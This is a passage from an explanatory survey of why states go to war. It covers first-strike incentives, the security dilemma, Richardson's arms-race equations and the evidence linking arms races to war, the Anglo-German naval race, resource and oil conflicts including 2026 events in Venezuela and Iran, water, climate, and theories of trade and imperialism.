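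The other concerns the advantage of striking first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first but only 0.45 if B does, and a war still costs each side 10 out of 100. A will attack unless it gets at least 65 in peace, and B will attack unless A gets 55 or less. No split satisfies both, although both would prefer a fair split to a war in which neither struck first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If the advantage were smaller, so that A's chances were 0.65 if it attacked first and 0.55 if B did, any split giving A between 55 and 65 would keep the peace.

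Jervis combines the two conditions into four situations:

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones** | Very dangerous. Even peaceful states behave like aggressors. | The dilemma exists, but careful states can all be fairly secure. |
| **Others can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can arm without causing alarm, but aggression may succeed. | Very safe. A state that buys offensive arms reveals its intentions. |

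He thinks most periods of history resemble the top right-hand cell, because attacking is usually harder than defending, but the armies and guns that support a fortress can also support an invasion. With nuclear weapons, how closely a state must track the other side's arsenal depends on the type of weapon. Missiles in fixed silos on land can destroy the other side's missiles, so each side has to watch how many the other builds. Missiles on submarines are hard to find and are not the main weapon for attacking other submarines, so two states that relied on them could each decide how many they needed without matching the other.

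Leaders' beliefs can matter more than the technology. Before 1914, most European leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win, because the last large wars had gone that way. They looked for allies in advance, reacted strongly to each other's military budgets and, once war seemed near, hurried to move first. Once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

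Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, notes that a large literature supports the idea that wars are likelier when attack is easier. But this does not hold for every kind of offensive advantage. Some weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely without favouring whoever strikes first, and Fearon points out that these weapons may make states that care mostly about survival more cautious. He also doubts that pressure to strike first started the war in 1914. The same powers had been at peace for years with the same weapons, and this pressure became a concern only late in the crisis.

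### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described arms races with a pair of equations. Let *x* and *y* be the military spending of two states. Their spending changes over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The terms *ky* and *lx* represent each state's reaction to the other's spending, while *ax* and *by* represent how the cost of a state's own arms slows its buildup. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances and ambitions that would make a state arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

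Spending stops changing when both equations equal zero, so *x* = (*ky* + *g*)/*a* and *y* = (*lx* + *h*)/*b*. If the second state adds 1 to its spending, the first eventually adds *k*/*a*, and the second responds to that by adding (*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*). Each full round multiplies the increase by *kl*/*ab*. The increases shrink, and the race settles down, only if

*ab* > *kl*.

The race is therefore stable when the drag of cost outweighs the reaction to the rival. If two identical states have a drag of 0.3 and grievances of 5, and each reacts to the other with a strength of 0.2, each ends up spending 5/(0.3 − 0.2) = 50. At a reaction strength of 0.25 each spends 100, and at 0.28 each spends 250. Above 0.3, spending grows without limit. When states are close to this threshold, a small increase in suspicion that makes them react more strongly to each other can double their spending.

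Spending can also fall in the unstable case. Suppose the reaction is 0.35 and the states feel goodwill instead of grievance, so that *g* and *h* are −5. Spending then grows if both states start above 100 and falls to zero if both start below it. As in a stag hunt, the same two states may end up armed or disarmed, and a joint cut large enough to bring them below 100 would achieve more than several small ones.

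Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War. The combined military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Each year's increase was almost exactly proportional to the amount by which spending exceeded £194 million, as the unstable case predicts. Jervis also thinks the theory fits this period well. But the test uses only four yearly increases, and other processes can produce accelerating growth.

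Later data are less clear. Military budgets change slowly, so two states' spending can rise together without either reacting to the other. Many apparent reactions between Israel and its Arab neighbours disappear when the analysis accounts for this. In one period Israel responded to Arab forces, but the Arab states did not respond to Israel's.

Richardson's equations also show only how spending could grow without limit, not why the states would then fight, and he presented them as what people would do if they did not stop to think. Rational states should want to avoid the waste of both arms races and war. Rider's *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) addresses this puzzle by treating an arms race as a costly way of revealing information, in which a state proves that it cares about a dispute by paying for weapons.

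SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes an arms race much as Richardson did, as a chain of actions and reactions. World military spending reached about $2.7 trillion in 2024, 9.4% more than in 2023 after inflation. Some of the rise came from wars already under way, so it does not show that the world is in a single arms race. Russia, which was fighting in Ukraine, increased its spending by 38%. In such cases war causes the arming, which makes it harder to tell whether arming causes war.

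### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) found a very strong link between arms races and war in disputes between major powers. To identify arms races, he multiplied the growth rates of the two sides' military spending before each dispute, so that the result would be high only if both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

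Critics found problems with Wallace's count. He treated each pair of opponents as a separate case, so most of the wars he counted came from the two world wars. One of his cases was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when Japan had already been at war for years. A very fast build-up by one side could also raise his index even when the other side was hardly arming.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed the measure and the way of counting cases, and studied serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Only 25% of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77% of the wars had no mutual build-up before them. He concluded that mutual build-ups had no apparent relationship to war. In one of his tests, 3 of the 13 disputes that followed a build-up became wars, compared with 9 of the 73 others. The first rate is about twice the second, but with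 so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested each of the competing measures of arms races with each of the competing lists of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. With Diehl's measure and a list of 257 disputes, 26% of the disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 8% of the others.

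A count from newer data covers 2,324 confrontations between rival states. A confrontation counts as a war if the two sides killed at least 1,000 people, and only build-ups that both states had begun beforehand are included. The measure of build-ups is provisional, but the rates are close to Sample's.

| Count | Became wars after a mutual build-up | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
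| Diehl, one test | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on rival states | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The last two rows suggest that a dispute is about three times as likely to become a war if both sides have been arming. About three quarters of the disputes in which both sides had been arming still did not become wars. Most wars began without a mutual build-up (17 of 31 in Sample's list and 180 of 200 in the newer one). An arms race is therefore a warning sign of war, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause one.

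All these counts start from disputes, so they may miss disputes that arming prevented. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals have an arms race and another 100 do not. In the first group, 10 pairs have a dispute, and 3 of those disputes become wars. In the second, 40 pairs have a dispute, and 4 of those disputes become wars. Disputes become wars three times as often in the first group, but that group has fewer wars because arming prevented many disputes.

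For this reason, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, studied arms races between long-term rivals, whether or not a dispute followed. They still found more disputes and wars after arms races, so deterrence does not seem to explain the earlier results.

A harder objection is that states arm because they already expect to fight. If two neighbours claim the same province, that dispute could explain both why they buy weapons and why they go to war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. The studies that compare rivals only reduce this problem, because rivals arm most when their rivalry is at its worst. In a study of Greece and Turkey, Nioutsikos attributes the stalemate in this research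 to the difficulty of measuring motives, which distinguish an arms race from two simultaneous build-ups.

Grey believed that the arms race had made the First World War "inevitable", and the peacemakers of 1919 made disarmament one of the aims of the League of Nations. But arming too slowly can also be dangerous. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* gives the example of the 1930s, when Britain, France and the United States failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. A build-up can provoke a state that is afraid and deter one that wants to expand, and the averages in the table combine both effects.

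### The Anglo-German naval race

The naval race between Britain and Germany is the usual example of arming that led to war. Britain depended on imported food and had long kept a fleet at least as large as the next two navies combined. Germany had the strongest army in Europe but only a modest navy until 1898, when Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz persuaded the German parliament to pay for 19 battleships. A second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. Tirpitz expected the German fleet to remain weaker than Britain's, but he wanted it strong enough that Britain, even if it won, would lose too many ships to face France and Russia afterwards. He thought this would lead Britain to avoid a fight and make concessions.

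The plan assumed that Britain would remain on bad terms with France and Russia. Instead, Britain allied with Japan in 1902, settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, and brought more of its battleships home.

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than any other battleship and carried ten heavy guns where older ships had four. It made every existing battleship out of date, including Britain's own, so Germany had a smaller gap to close. In 1908 Germany decided to start four large ships a year. The next year the British Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly building faster than that and might have 17 or 21 dreadnoughts by 1912. The government had been arguing over whether to order four ships or six, but the press and the opposition, under the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", pushed it to order eight. Germany had about nine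 by 1912, so an overestimate had helped to drive the race.

Britain and Germany each had reason to fear the other's navy. Grey told King Edward VII that if the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. But as Jervis points out, the British fleet could seize Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel, so a navy that Britain needed for its safety also threatened Germany. Warships were hard to classify as offensive or defensive, which made the dilemma worse.

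Attempts to stop the race failed. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss limits. Germany wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral if Germany fought a war in Europe, but Britain refused. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, then announced that Britain would keep 16 dreadnoughts for every 10 German ones. He also proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start building a new ship. Germany declined. It had less to gain from a freeze, which would have preserved the British lead.

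The race slowed soon afterwards. Germany was worried about the French and Russian armies, and in 1913 it put its money into a large increase in its own. It was starting only two or three large ships a year, and Tirpitz said publicly that he could accept the ratio of 16 to 10. A British squadron was on a friendly visit to the German port of Kiel in June 1914 when news came of the Austrian archduke's assassination in Sarajevo. Because Germany had slowed its shipbuilding, historians such as Niall Ferguson argue that Britain had won the race before 1914. Others object that Tirpitz still hoped to resume building and that the Admiralty continued to treat Germany as its main enemy.

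If the race had largely ended, it can't have caused the war through the runaway process in Richardson's equations. It may still have contributed indirectly. German shipbuilding had persuaded many British leaders that Germany was a threat and made it easier for them to cooperate with France, which mattered when they had to decide whether to fight. Disputes over empire also pushed Britain towards France and Russia, so it is hard to say how much the shipbuilding contributed.

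The navies did not hurry anyone into war. Mines, submarines and coastal guns made it dangerous to attack a fleet in port, and both navies prepared to defend themselves when the fighting began. The armies were under much more pressure to move first. They were also still growing, and Russia's plan to complete a large army expansion by 1917 gave German generals a reason to prefer war in 1914.

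## Do states go to war over scarce resources?

The race-to-the-bottom argument can be extended to predict that once competitors deplete a resource, states will fight over what is left. Economic theory shows how this could happen, though the evidence supports a weaker claim. Oil near a border makes armed clashes more likely, but states have seldom gone to war mainly to capture oil, and they usually settle disputes over rivers by treaty. Heat and drought seem to raise the risk of violence mostly within countries.

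### How depletion could lead to invasion

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) models a country that has none of a resource, such as oil, and buys it from a country with a fixed stock. Many small firms own the stock, and none can affect the price. Each year the buying country decides how much to spend on weapons and whether to invade. If it invades, it gets part of the remaining stock without paying for it, and the war destroys the rest.

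The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which people buy less when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is one half, the price has to quadruple before people buy half as much, so they spend twice as much in total. If it is 2, a price rise of about 40% is enough to halve purchases, and total spending falls. So when the elasticity is below 1, the buying country spends more and more as the stock shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates for oil of 0.01 to 0.1 in the short run, and higher but still below 1 in the long run.

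Suppose the elasticity is one half, the weapons for an invasion cost 300, and the buying country values its future payments at 100 when the stock is full. Invading saves those payments but may leave the country with less oil.

| Stock remaining | Future payments | Gain from invading if it captures all the stock | Gain if it captures 80% | Gain if it captures 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | −200 | −225 | −350 |
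| Half | 200 | −100 | −150 | −400 |
| A quarter | 400 | 100 | 0 | −500 |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 700 | 450 | −800 |

An invader that captures everything should attack once less than a third of the stock remains. If people value next year's consumption at 0.9 of this year's, the firms sell about 5% of the remaining stock each year and reach that point after 21 years. With this elasticity, war is never worthwhile unless the invader captures more than half the stock. With an elasticity of 0.1, it has to capture more than 77%, because it finds it harder to do without the oil that the war destroys.

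Suppose everyone expects an invasion in year 21. Any firm that still owns oil at that point will lose it, so every firm sells all its oil beforehand. The buying country would then find nothing left to seize, so it attacks earlier, and the firms respond by selling earlier still. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". If the firms can extract as fast as they like, the war comes in the first year. If their capacity is limited, the war can come later, and they extract at full capacity until it does.

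The firms make the same mistake as the boats in the fishery. Each considers the price it receives but not how its sales affect the buying country's incentive to invade. A firm that held back oil to keep the peace would be too small to prevent a war and would lose its oil anyway. In the model, war therefore breaks out even if the selling country's losses would be infinite, provided the invader can capture nearly all of the stock.

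An elasticity above 1 reverses the result. The buying country's payments then fall as the stock shrinks, so if it prefers peace now, it will keep preferring peace.

### When the selling country's government takes control

The selling country's government can avoid this outcome by controlling sales itself. It sells more slowly than competing firms would, so the stock does not become as scarce, and it offers the buying country terms just good enough to make peace as attractive as war.

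The selling country's government cannot bind itself to offer good terms next year, so the buying country has to arm every year to keep its threat believable. The selling country in effect pays for those weapons by charging less. Suppose the weapons never cost more than 5 a year and the selling country values a cost 0.9 times as much for each year it is delayed. The weapons from next year on then cost it at most 0.9 × 5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 in total. If losing a war would cost it more than 45, it will keep the peace.

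State control can also provoke a war. In a competitive market the buying country arms only if it is about to invade. Under state control it is always armed and, if demand is inelastic, arms more heavily as the stock shrinks. Without a ceiling on the cost of weapons, the cost of arming can eventually exceed what the selling country would lose in a war, and its government then stops making acceptable offers. Powell's armed peace failed for a similar reason, since it cost more than a war.

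Competition among buyers increases spending on weapons. In one version of the model, several countries want the same stock, and each spends on weapons in proportion to (*N* − 1)/*N*, where *N* is the number of countries and the stock per country stays the same. Each country spends 60% more when there are five countries than when there are two, but only another 12.5% more when there are ten.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with the War of the Pacific (1879–1884), in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru for the guano and nitrates of the Atacama Desert. Chile and Bolivia's long border dispute had caused little trouble until farmers and explosives makers began to want the minerals. Demand was inelastic, since British farmers kept buying nitrates when the price rose. An 1866 treaty divided the guano revenue equally between Chile and Bolivia, and an 1872 agreement promised joint regulation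 of the industry, but this attempt at control failed. After the war, nitrates came to supply 48% of the Chilean government's revenue.

The War of the Pacific shows that a valuable discovery can turn a dormant border dispute into a serious one. It is weaker evidence for the part of the model about depletion, because the deposits became more valuable mainly as demand grew, not as the stock ran down. The immediate cause was that Bolivia broke a treaty promise by raising taxes on a Chilean nitrate company in 1878. When Bolivia then moved to seize the company's property, Chile sent troops. This is a commitment problem, but the broken promise was about taxes, not future supplies.

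### Oil near borders

An invader gains more from a war if the resource is easy to reach. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015), in *The geography of interstate resource wars*, build a theory on this point. Suppose a war between states A and B would cost each of them 20 and would move the border 50 kilometres one way or the other, with equal probability. An oil field worth 100 lies 30 kilometres inside B. A has an even chance of capturing the field, so its expected gain from a war is 50 − 20 = 30. If the field were 80 kilometres inside B, A could not reach it and would expect to lose 20. A would also expect to lose 20 if each state had such a field 30 kilometres from the border, because A would be as likely to lose its own field as to capture B's.

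The theory therefore predicts the most conflict when only one country has oil and that oil is close to the border. To test this, Caselli and colleagues measured the distance from oil fields to the border for pairs of neighbouring countries since the Second World War. When only one country had oil and it lay very near the border, conflict was more than three times as likely as when neither had any. When the oil lay far from the border, conflict was not clearly more likely than when neither had any. When both countries had oil, they fought more if one country's fields were much closer to the border than the other's.

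The comparison uses country fixed effects to control for each country's lasting characteristics, so a country that quarrels with all its neighbours does not drive the result. Another difficulty is that governments may have drawn borders with oil in mind, or moved them by force to take it in. New discoveries help because a field found after a border was settled cannot have influenced the border's location. They do not solve the problem completely, since companies may avoid prospecting where they expect trouble.

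"Conflict" in this research means a dispute in which at least one state used military force. Most such disputes are far smaller than wars, so the results are better evidence that oil near a border causes clashes than that it causes invasions. The location of oil seems to matter more than who owns it. Oil exporters as a group do not seem to be attacked more often than other countries, although they are slightly more likely to start minor disputes with countries that export no oil.

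### Are oil wars a myth?

In *The Oil Wars Myth*, the political scientist Emily Meierding (2020) examines individual conflicts instead of their averages. She argues that countries do not launch major wars to acquire oil, because the obstacles deter even the most powerful of them. An invasion can damage the oil industry. In early 1991, for example, Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 of Kuwait's wells during the war in which an American-led coalition drove them out. Local people can also resist an occupation by attacking pipelines and wells, and other countries can retaliate with sanctions or troops. Oil companies hesitate to invest where nobody knows who will govern in ten years.

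These costs challenge a central assumption of the Acemoglu model. If an invader ends up with less than half of a country's oil, or can't sell what it holds, growing scarcity will not make invasion worthwhile.

Meierding classified 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 in territories with oil. In most, oil did not motivate the fighting. Fewer than 20 were "oil spats", minor confrontations such as those between Greece and Turkey and between China and Vietnam, none of which grew into a larger armed conflict. In a few "oil campaigns", states already at war tried to seize oil so they could keep fighting. Meierding's examples in Lawfare include Germany's advance into the Caucasus and Japan's invasion of the Dutch East Indies during the Second World War.

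Meierding calls Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait an "oil gambit". Saddam Hussein's government was in deep financial trouble after its war with Iran and believed the United States was trying to bring it down. In Meierding's account, the government seized Kuwait's oil because it thought its survival was at stake, not out of simple greed.

In *Roundtable 13-4* (Karam, Ashford and colleagues, 2021), critics of Meierding's book accepted that oil wars are rare but questioned the definition. Emma Ashford asked whether the invasion of Kuwait differed from a classic oil war in anything except the Iraqi leaders' motives and caution. Jeff Colgan agreed that oil was never the only cause of a war but said it could still have been one of the causes. Meierding answered that the book never denied this. It claims that oil has not been the primary cause of a war between states, "with one possible exception".

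The number of resource wars depends on the definition, because few wars have a single cause. Counting only wars in which leaders wanted oil and nothing else will give a total close to zero, while counting every war in a territory with oil will include many that would have happened anyway.

Colgan's 2013 article, "Fueling the Fire", describes eight ways in which oil leads to war, one of which is conquest. Oil income can protect an aggressive leader from opposition at home. It can pay for armed groups abroad, as Iran's has for Hezbollah, and it can draw outsiders into a producer's civil war. States may also fight to stop a rival from dominating the oil market, or to control pipelines and shipping lanes. The presence of foreign oil workers can help extremists recruit, and importers seeking a producer's favour may block joint action against it. Colgan estimates that at least one of the eight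 was involved in a quarter to a half of the wars between states since 1973.

Because Colgan's list is broad, it may help to reconcile Meierding's cases with the findings on oil near borders. If oil very near a border triples the risk of conflict, about two thirds of the conflicts between those neighbours would not have happened without it. Yet Ashford calculates that over 85% of the conflicts in Meierding's data had little to do with oil. Part of the gap comes from the samples, since Meierding included oil anywhere in a disputed territory, not only oil near a border. Oil may also raise the risk of fighting even when leaders are not trying to seize it, for instance by paying for weapons. Finally, some of the statistical link may not be causal.

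### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

On 3 January 2026 American special forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Venezuela raid is about the oil* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says that the stated legal basis was an arrest warrant for narco-terrorism but that the real aim was to keep the oil from Russia and China. Hours after the raid, President Trump said that the United States would "take back the oil" that had been "stolen from us". *Oil, Power, and the Climate Stakes of the U.S. Move in Venezuela* (Hill, Iversen and Hart, 2026) reports that the administration then said it would control Venezuela's oil sales indefinitely.

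Leaders rarely name oil as a motive. In 2003 American officials repeatedly denied that they were invading Iraq for its oil, and the occupation left Iraqis in charge of it. Colgan, in Good Authority's *Trump made a clear choice* (2026), calls the raid a return to "petro-imperialism", in which whoever can use force controls oil production and profits. Colgan argues that the 1991 war served consumers more, because it aimed to stop Iraq from controlling enough oil to manipulate the world price.

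Other writers doubt that oil explains the raid. *Ignore everything Trump says about Venezuela*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that fighting for more supply made no sense because the market was heading for a large surplus in 2026. CSIS's *美国军事介入的石油动机* ("The Oil Motive in American Military Intervention"), a Chinese analysis in translation, points out that the United States produces more than enough oil and argues that Washington wanted commercial interests in Venezuela's oil, not the oil itself.

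In *Explaining Trump's Oil Grab*, Meierding (2026) accepts that oil was one motive but lists several others, including removing an illegitimate leader, limiting immigration, putting pressure on Cuba and pushing rivals out of the Western Hemisphere.

If the United States raided Venezuela partly for oil, it was not because oil was scarce. Klare (2026) recalls in *Take the Oil* that Trump had been saying for years that the United States should have taken Iraq's oil. The oil may also have been available without a raid. O'Neill (2026) reports in *Trump Got Venezuela's Oil. Venezuelans Are Still Waiting for Democracy* that two days before his capture, Maduro said in an interview that he was ready for serious negotiations on opening the industry to American investment. Washington had some reason to distrust such an offer, since Exxon Mobil's chief executive has said that Venezuela expropriated the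 company twice.

The raid avoided most of the problems Meierding lists. It did not damage the oil industry, it left no troops in the country for Venezuelans to attack, and no other government was willing to challenge the United States over it. Oil companies' reluctance to invest is harder to overcome. Venezuela's output had fallen from more than 3 million barrels a day to less than 1 million in 20 years, and restoring it would cost an estimated $100 billion over a decade.

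By September the US and Venezuelan governments had made a deal that formally gave the United States control over Venezuela's oil, according to Jacobin's *Trump’s Oil Deal Is a Return to Venezuela’s Colonial Past* (2026), which condemns it. La Verdad's *Trump afirma que EE. UU. se apoderó de Venezuela y sus reservas* (2026) reports that in early December Trump said the United States had taken over Venezuela and its reserves, and defended using special forces rather than diplomacy. But formal control will be worth little unless companies decide it is safe to invest.

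In the Gulf, oil became a target after the fighting started. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Kharg Island* (2026) lists the main obstacles to a settlement as Iran's nuclear programme and the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Gulf, which Iran had blocked.

On 11 June Trump threatened to seize Kharg Island, which handles about 90% of Iran's crude exports. He said the United States would take total control of Iran's oil and gas markets, "much like we have with Venezuela" (Space War, *Trump vows to take Iran oil terminals, launch new strikes*). Later that day he called off the threatened strikes, citing progress in peace talks, but kept a naval blockade in place.

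Supporters of seizing Kharg Island valued it mainly as leverage to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and weaken the Iranian government, so the threat resembles Meierding's oil campaigns more than a war for oil. Iran's hold on the strait fits Colgan's point about shipping lanes. Analysts thought the war had raised Iran's oil revenue because Iran still controlled who could pass. They also expected an attack on Kharg to raise world oil prices, a cost the attacker would share.

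### Rivers

People often predict wars over water. In 1980 Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then an Egyptian minister, said that the next war in his region would be over the waters of the Nile. Egypt protested and made threats for more than a decade over Ethiopia's huge dam on the Blue Nile, but it did not go to war, and the dam opened in 2025.

The geographer Aaron Wolf and colleagues collected 1,831 dealings between states over shared rivers in the second half of the twentieth century. Of these, 1,228 were cooperative and 507 were hostile, and most of the hostile ones were only verbal. Only 37 involved violence, 30 of them between Israel and a neighbour. Over the same period states signed about 150 water treaties. The most recent war Wolf found that was fought specifically over water was between the Mesopotamian cities of Lagash and Umma, some 4,500 years ago.

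Water can be one of several causes of a war. Acemoglu and colleagues think it was in the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israel and its Arab neighbours were competing for the Jordan. Hans Petter Wollebæk Toset, Nils Petter Gleditsch and Håvard Hegre found in a 2000 study that neighbouring states that share a river have had somewhat more armed disputes than other neighbours, though many of those disputes may have had nothing to do with the water.

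War over a river is seldom worthwhile. A downstream country would have to seize the land upstream and hold it for as long as it wanted the water. An upstream country already controls the flow, so it has no need to invade. Desalinating water or switching to crops that need less of it also often costs less than a war. India and Pakistan kept to their 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers through three wars. In April 2025, however, India suspended it after an attack on tourists in Kashmir, and Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war.

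### Heat, drought and violence

Climate change could make water and farmland scarcer in many places at once. In 2013 the economists Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel pooled 60 studies that mostly compared the same place in different years. For each standard deviation (a measure of how much a place's weather usually varies) towards more heat or more extreme rainfall, the median estimates were 4% more violence between individuals and 14% more conflict between groups. A 14% increase would raise a country's yearly risk of armed conflict from, say, 5% to 5.7%.

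In 2010 the political scientist Halvard Buhaug challenged an earlier study by Burke and others that linked hotter years to civil wars in Africa. He showed that the link disappeared under other reasonable definitions of civil war and other statistical models. In 2014 Buhaug and 25 colleagues criticised a companion review by Hsiang and Burke. They objected to how it chose studies and to how it combined results about different kinds of violence and weather as if they measured a single effect. After correcting some of these problems, they found the evidence mixed and inconclusive.

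In a 2015 analysis of 55 studies, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel estimated that a standard deviation of extra heat increased conflict between groups by 11.3% and violence between individuals by 2.4% on average. These effects were somewhat smaller than earlier estimates.

In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues questioned 11 experts at length, among them Burke, Buhaug and Fearon. The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced 3% to 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. They agreed that poverty, weak governments, inequality between groups and recent violence mattered much more. For a world 4°C warmer, they estimated a 26% chance that climate would substantially increase the risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, also judged in 2022 that climate had a weak influence on conflict compared with social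 and economic causes.

Nearly all of this research concerns violence inside countries. In a 2014 study of disputes between states, Colleen Devlin and Cullen Hendrix found that two countries were less likely to clash in years when both had less rain than usual. Drought may leave both governments too busy with problems at home to start a conflict abroad.

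## Does commercial rivalry lead to war or prevent it?

Firms compete for customers and places to invest as well as for oil and water. One tradition holds that this competition pushes governments into war, and another that trade gives them a reason to keep the peace. Statistical evidence favours the view that trade between two countries discourages war between them, but trade with the rest of the world may make neighbours more willing to fight each other.

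### The case that rivalry leads to war

The English economist J. A. Hobson argued in *Imperialism, A Study* (1902) that unequal incomes drove imperial expansion. Factories made more goods than workers could afford, and the rich saved more than they could profitably invest at home. Competition cut prices until firms merged into trusts. A trust earned more by limiting output, so its owners had more savings and fewer places to invest them at home. They wanted their government to secure foreign markets by annexation, at taxpayers' expense.

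Hobson's main example was the United States, which had just taken Hawaii and the Philippines and occupied Cuba. Its manufactured exports had risen from £31 million in 1890 to £88 million in 1900. He did not think empire benefited a whole nation, since Britain's most profitable trade was with rival industrial countries. He argued that if workers earned more, or the state taxed the surplus and spent it, people at home could buy the extra goods and the motive for conquest would disappear.

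Lenin, in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism* (1917), thought reform could not remove the pressure. Large firms were already dividing the world between them. In 1907, General Electric took the United States and Canada, while its German counterpart, AEG, took Germany, Austria, Russia and several other countries. Lenin expected such deals to last only while the partners' relative strength stayed the same, and it was changing quickly. Between 1892 and 1912, Germany's pig iron output rose from 4.9 million to 17.6 million tonnes, while Britain's rose from 6.8 million to 9 million. Yet Britain had far more colonies, and Lenin asked what means "other than war" capitalism had to remove this mismatch between industrial strength and colonies. In a later preface, he called the First World War a war for the division of the world.

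This resembles the commitment problem between a declining power and a rising one, but the parties can renegotiate, as one of Lenin's examples shows. In 1884 British, German and Belgian makers of railway track agreed to split their export markets 66%, 27% and 7%. The deal collapsed in 1886. When the firms revived it in 1904, the British accepted a cut to 53.5% and the Belgian share rose to 17.67%, without a war. Lenin regarded peaceful and violent redivision as two forms of the same struggle, and the difference between them as secondary. That view may suit a theory of capitalism, but it doesn't explain why a rivalry turns violent.

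Hobson's theory also fits poorly with where British investors sent their money. Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback studied British investment from 1865 to 1914 and found that most of the capital sent abroad went to independent countries and self-governing colonies, not to the tropical territories that Britain was annexing.

### The case that trade prevents war

Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable, because much of a modern country's wealth consists of credit and contracts, which a conqueror would destroy by trying to seize them. If a German army looted the Bank of England, German firms that borrowed and traded through London would suffer too. If the army respected private property, the inhabitants would keep their wealth. Angell thought war was futile but still possible, so its outbreak in 1914 did not refute him.

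But a conqueror can also tax people without taking their property. The political scientist Peter Liberman showed in 1996 that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial economies it occupied in western Europe.

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter went further in an essay from the end of the First World War, reprinted in 2015 as *Capitalism Will (Eventually) Displace Imperialism*. He thought the urge to conquer was left over from the age of absolute monarchs, and that business life gave people other uses for their energy. Under free trade, he argued, no class gains from conquest as such, because people can buy raw materials and build railways abroad as easily as if their own country ruled there. War does enrich arms makers, but they are a small minority.

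Schumpeter made one large exception. A cartel protected by a high tariff can charge high prices at home and dump the rest of its output cheaply abroad. When cartels in several countries do this, they undercut one another in a costly race to the bottom in export prices. Force can then look like a way to break down a rival's tariff or take over its market. Hobson also blamed trusts that grew up behind tariffs, but unlike him, Schumpeter thought this was not a normal result of capitalism, because England had grown rich without protection.

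They also drew opposite conclusions from the United States. Schumpeter considered it the least imperialist of the capitalist countries, partly because it had not conquered Mexico, although it had annexed about half of Mexico's territory in 1848. According to the Mises Institute's *Explaining Imperialism*, Schumpeter defined imperialism so narrowly that his theory explains very little of the period's territorial expansion.

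### What leaders expect

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that both traditions leave out leaders' expectations about future trade. Suppose trade with a rival is worth 50 to a state, losing that trade would leave it 50 worse off, and a war to secure its supplies would leave it 10 worse off on balance. If *q* is the probability that trade will continue, peace is worth 50*q* − 50(1 − *q*), or 100*q* − 50. War looks better when *q* is below 0.4. A state that is twice as dependent would gain or lose 100 and prefer war when *q* is below 0.45. Dependence therefore strengthens the case for peace when the future of trade looks secure and the case for war when it does not.

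Japan in 1941 fits Copeland's argument well. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer, and Japan attacked in December. But the embargo was a response to Japan's move into southern Indochina. A government that plans to expand by force has good reason to expect its trade to suffer, so pessimism about trade may be a result of aggression as well as a cause. Leaders' expectations are also hard to measure, and Copeland relies mainly on historical documents to establish them.

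### Trade and disputes since 1885

Oneal and Russett (1999), in *The Kantian Peace*, studied pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992. They measured each country's trade with the other as a share of its national income and used the lower figure, reasoning that the less dependent country is freer to start a fight. Pairs that depended more on each other's trade had fewer military disputes, even after allowing for distance, relative power and democracy. In a 2001 book, they estimated that a pair whose dependence was one standard deviation above the typical level had a 43% lower risk of a dispute in a given year.

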